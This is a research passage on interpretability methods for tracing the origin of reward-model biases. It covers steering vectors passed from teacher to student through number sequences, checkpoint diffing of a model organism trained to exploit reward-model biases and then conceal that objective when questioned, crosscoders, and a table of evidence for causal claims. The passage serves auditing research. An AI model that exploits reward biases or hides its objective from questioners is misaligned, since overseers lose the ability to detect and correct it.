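Tracing a direction is easier if the experimenter put it there. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt build on the finding that a language model can pick up another model's preference from number sequences. They learn a vector that makes a teacher model produce a target phrase, such as "owl", and add it to the teacher's hidden states over a chosen range of layers while the teacher writes numbers. They then fine-tune an unsteered copy of the teacher on 10,000 of these sequences.

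At each layer, the experimenters measured the average change in the student's hidden state and its cosine with the teacher's steering vector. The cosine was highest around the layers where they had steered the teacher, and the peak moved later when they started steering at a later layer. Subtracting the vector from the teacher's hidden states generally reversed the direction of the student's shift. Because the experimenters chose both the direction and the layers, these results are much stronger evidence that the shift came from the teacher's texts than a probe on the student alone could provide.

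Morgulis and Hewitt also tried to recover the vector from the numbers. They froze the original student and trained a single added vector, along with its strength and range of layers, to make the sequences more probable. Across four language models, the result had a high cosine similarity with the teacher's vector, while sequences from an unsteered teacher gave values near zero. The method requires the bias to be one fixed vector. In preliminary tests, it failed when the teacher's preference came from a written instruction. The transfer also varied so much between seeds that a topic that transferred strongly with one might not transfer at all with another.

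A version for reward models would fit the vector with the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs. The vector would have to be added before the final layer, because adding it to both final hidden states leaves the score difference, and therefore the loss, unchanged. When it is added earlier, later layers can turn it into different score changes for the two responses.

The experimenter would also have to decide whether the steered model writes responses or judges them. In one condition, it could write one response in each pair for an unsteered model to judge, and in another, it could judge pairs written by an unsteered model. If the vector appeared in the reward model only after steered judging, it would have been transmitted through the labels. An ordinary bias, however, has no known original vector to compare with the recovered one.

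### Following features through training

Saved checkpoints show when a feature appears. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) provide an unusually clear sequence in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained a language model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. They then used DPO to make it exploit such biases, and a second round of DPO to make it hide this when questioned. Each stage froze the earlier adapters and trained a new one, so an investigator knows exactly which weights each stage added. Exploitation increased with the first round of DPO, but confessions fell to nearly zero only after the second.

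A separate analysis compared how strongly sparse-autoencoder features respond to answers that hide the objective and to answers that confess it. For a feature associated with appreciative deflection, the difference was about zero after training on the documents (−0.0002), still small after the first DPO stage (−0.0046), and 0.0398 after the concealment training. For another feature, the difference fell from 0.0493 to 0.0045 and then rose to 0.0168, a rise that comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed.

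These features came from a search for differences in the final model, so they are likely to look weaker at earlier stages. The answers also appear to come from the dataset used for the concealment training, so only the final checkpoint had learned from them. Even a feature that truly appears at the last stage may depend on earlier stages. Applying the concealment training directly to the original Llama would test this.

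Comparing a feature across checkpoints requires knowing that it is the same feature in each. A crosscoder learns one shared set of features for several checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to compare pretraining checkpoints, for example after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, and estimates how much each feature's effect on a task changes between them. Stage-wise diffing instead retrains a sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint and keeps the features aligned. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), this can reveal that a feature has rotated or become more specialised, changes that a shared set of features would average away. Stage-wise diffing requires every checkpoint to have the same architecture and vocabulary.

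A reward model meets that requirement because it keeps its starting model's transformer and vocabulary. Researchers could save checkpoints during preference training and track a hedging feature's activation and its effect on the score. The effect on the score can only be tracked from the start of preference training, because the starting model has no scoring head. If a feature appears during preference training, its timing alone doesn't show whether the texts or the labels caused it, since every update uses both.

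### Which causal claims the designs support

The claims below become progressively harder to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The finished model encodes the attribute | A probe that works on new prompts and clearly beats one trained on control labels |
| The starting model already encoded it | The same probing procedure on the starting checkpoint |
| Preference training strengthened the encoding | A consistent increase from the starting checkpoint over several seeds |
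| The preference data gave the attribute weight in the score | Score differences on counterfactual pairs that disappear on average over many shuffles of the labels |
| The texts caused the bias | A change in those differences when only the texts change and the labelling standard stays the same |
| The labels caused the bias | A change in those differences when only the labels change |

Tracing a probe result to pretraining would require models with different pretraining but identical later training. Comparing Llama with Gemma comes close, but they differ in architecture and instruction tuning as well as pretraining text. Only retraining one of them on altered text could show which part of the text was responsible.

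Removing one suspected cause at a time can also miss both. Suppose the fully neutral model has an AUC of 0.60 and the other three models in the two-by-two design have 0.90. A developer who started from the fully biased model and replaced only the labels, or only the texts, would see no change and might conclude that the replaced part was harmless. They would also have to test the fully neutral model to find that biased labels or biased texts alone are enough to produce the whole effect.
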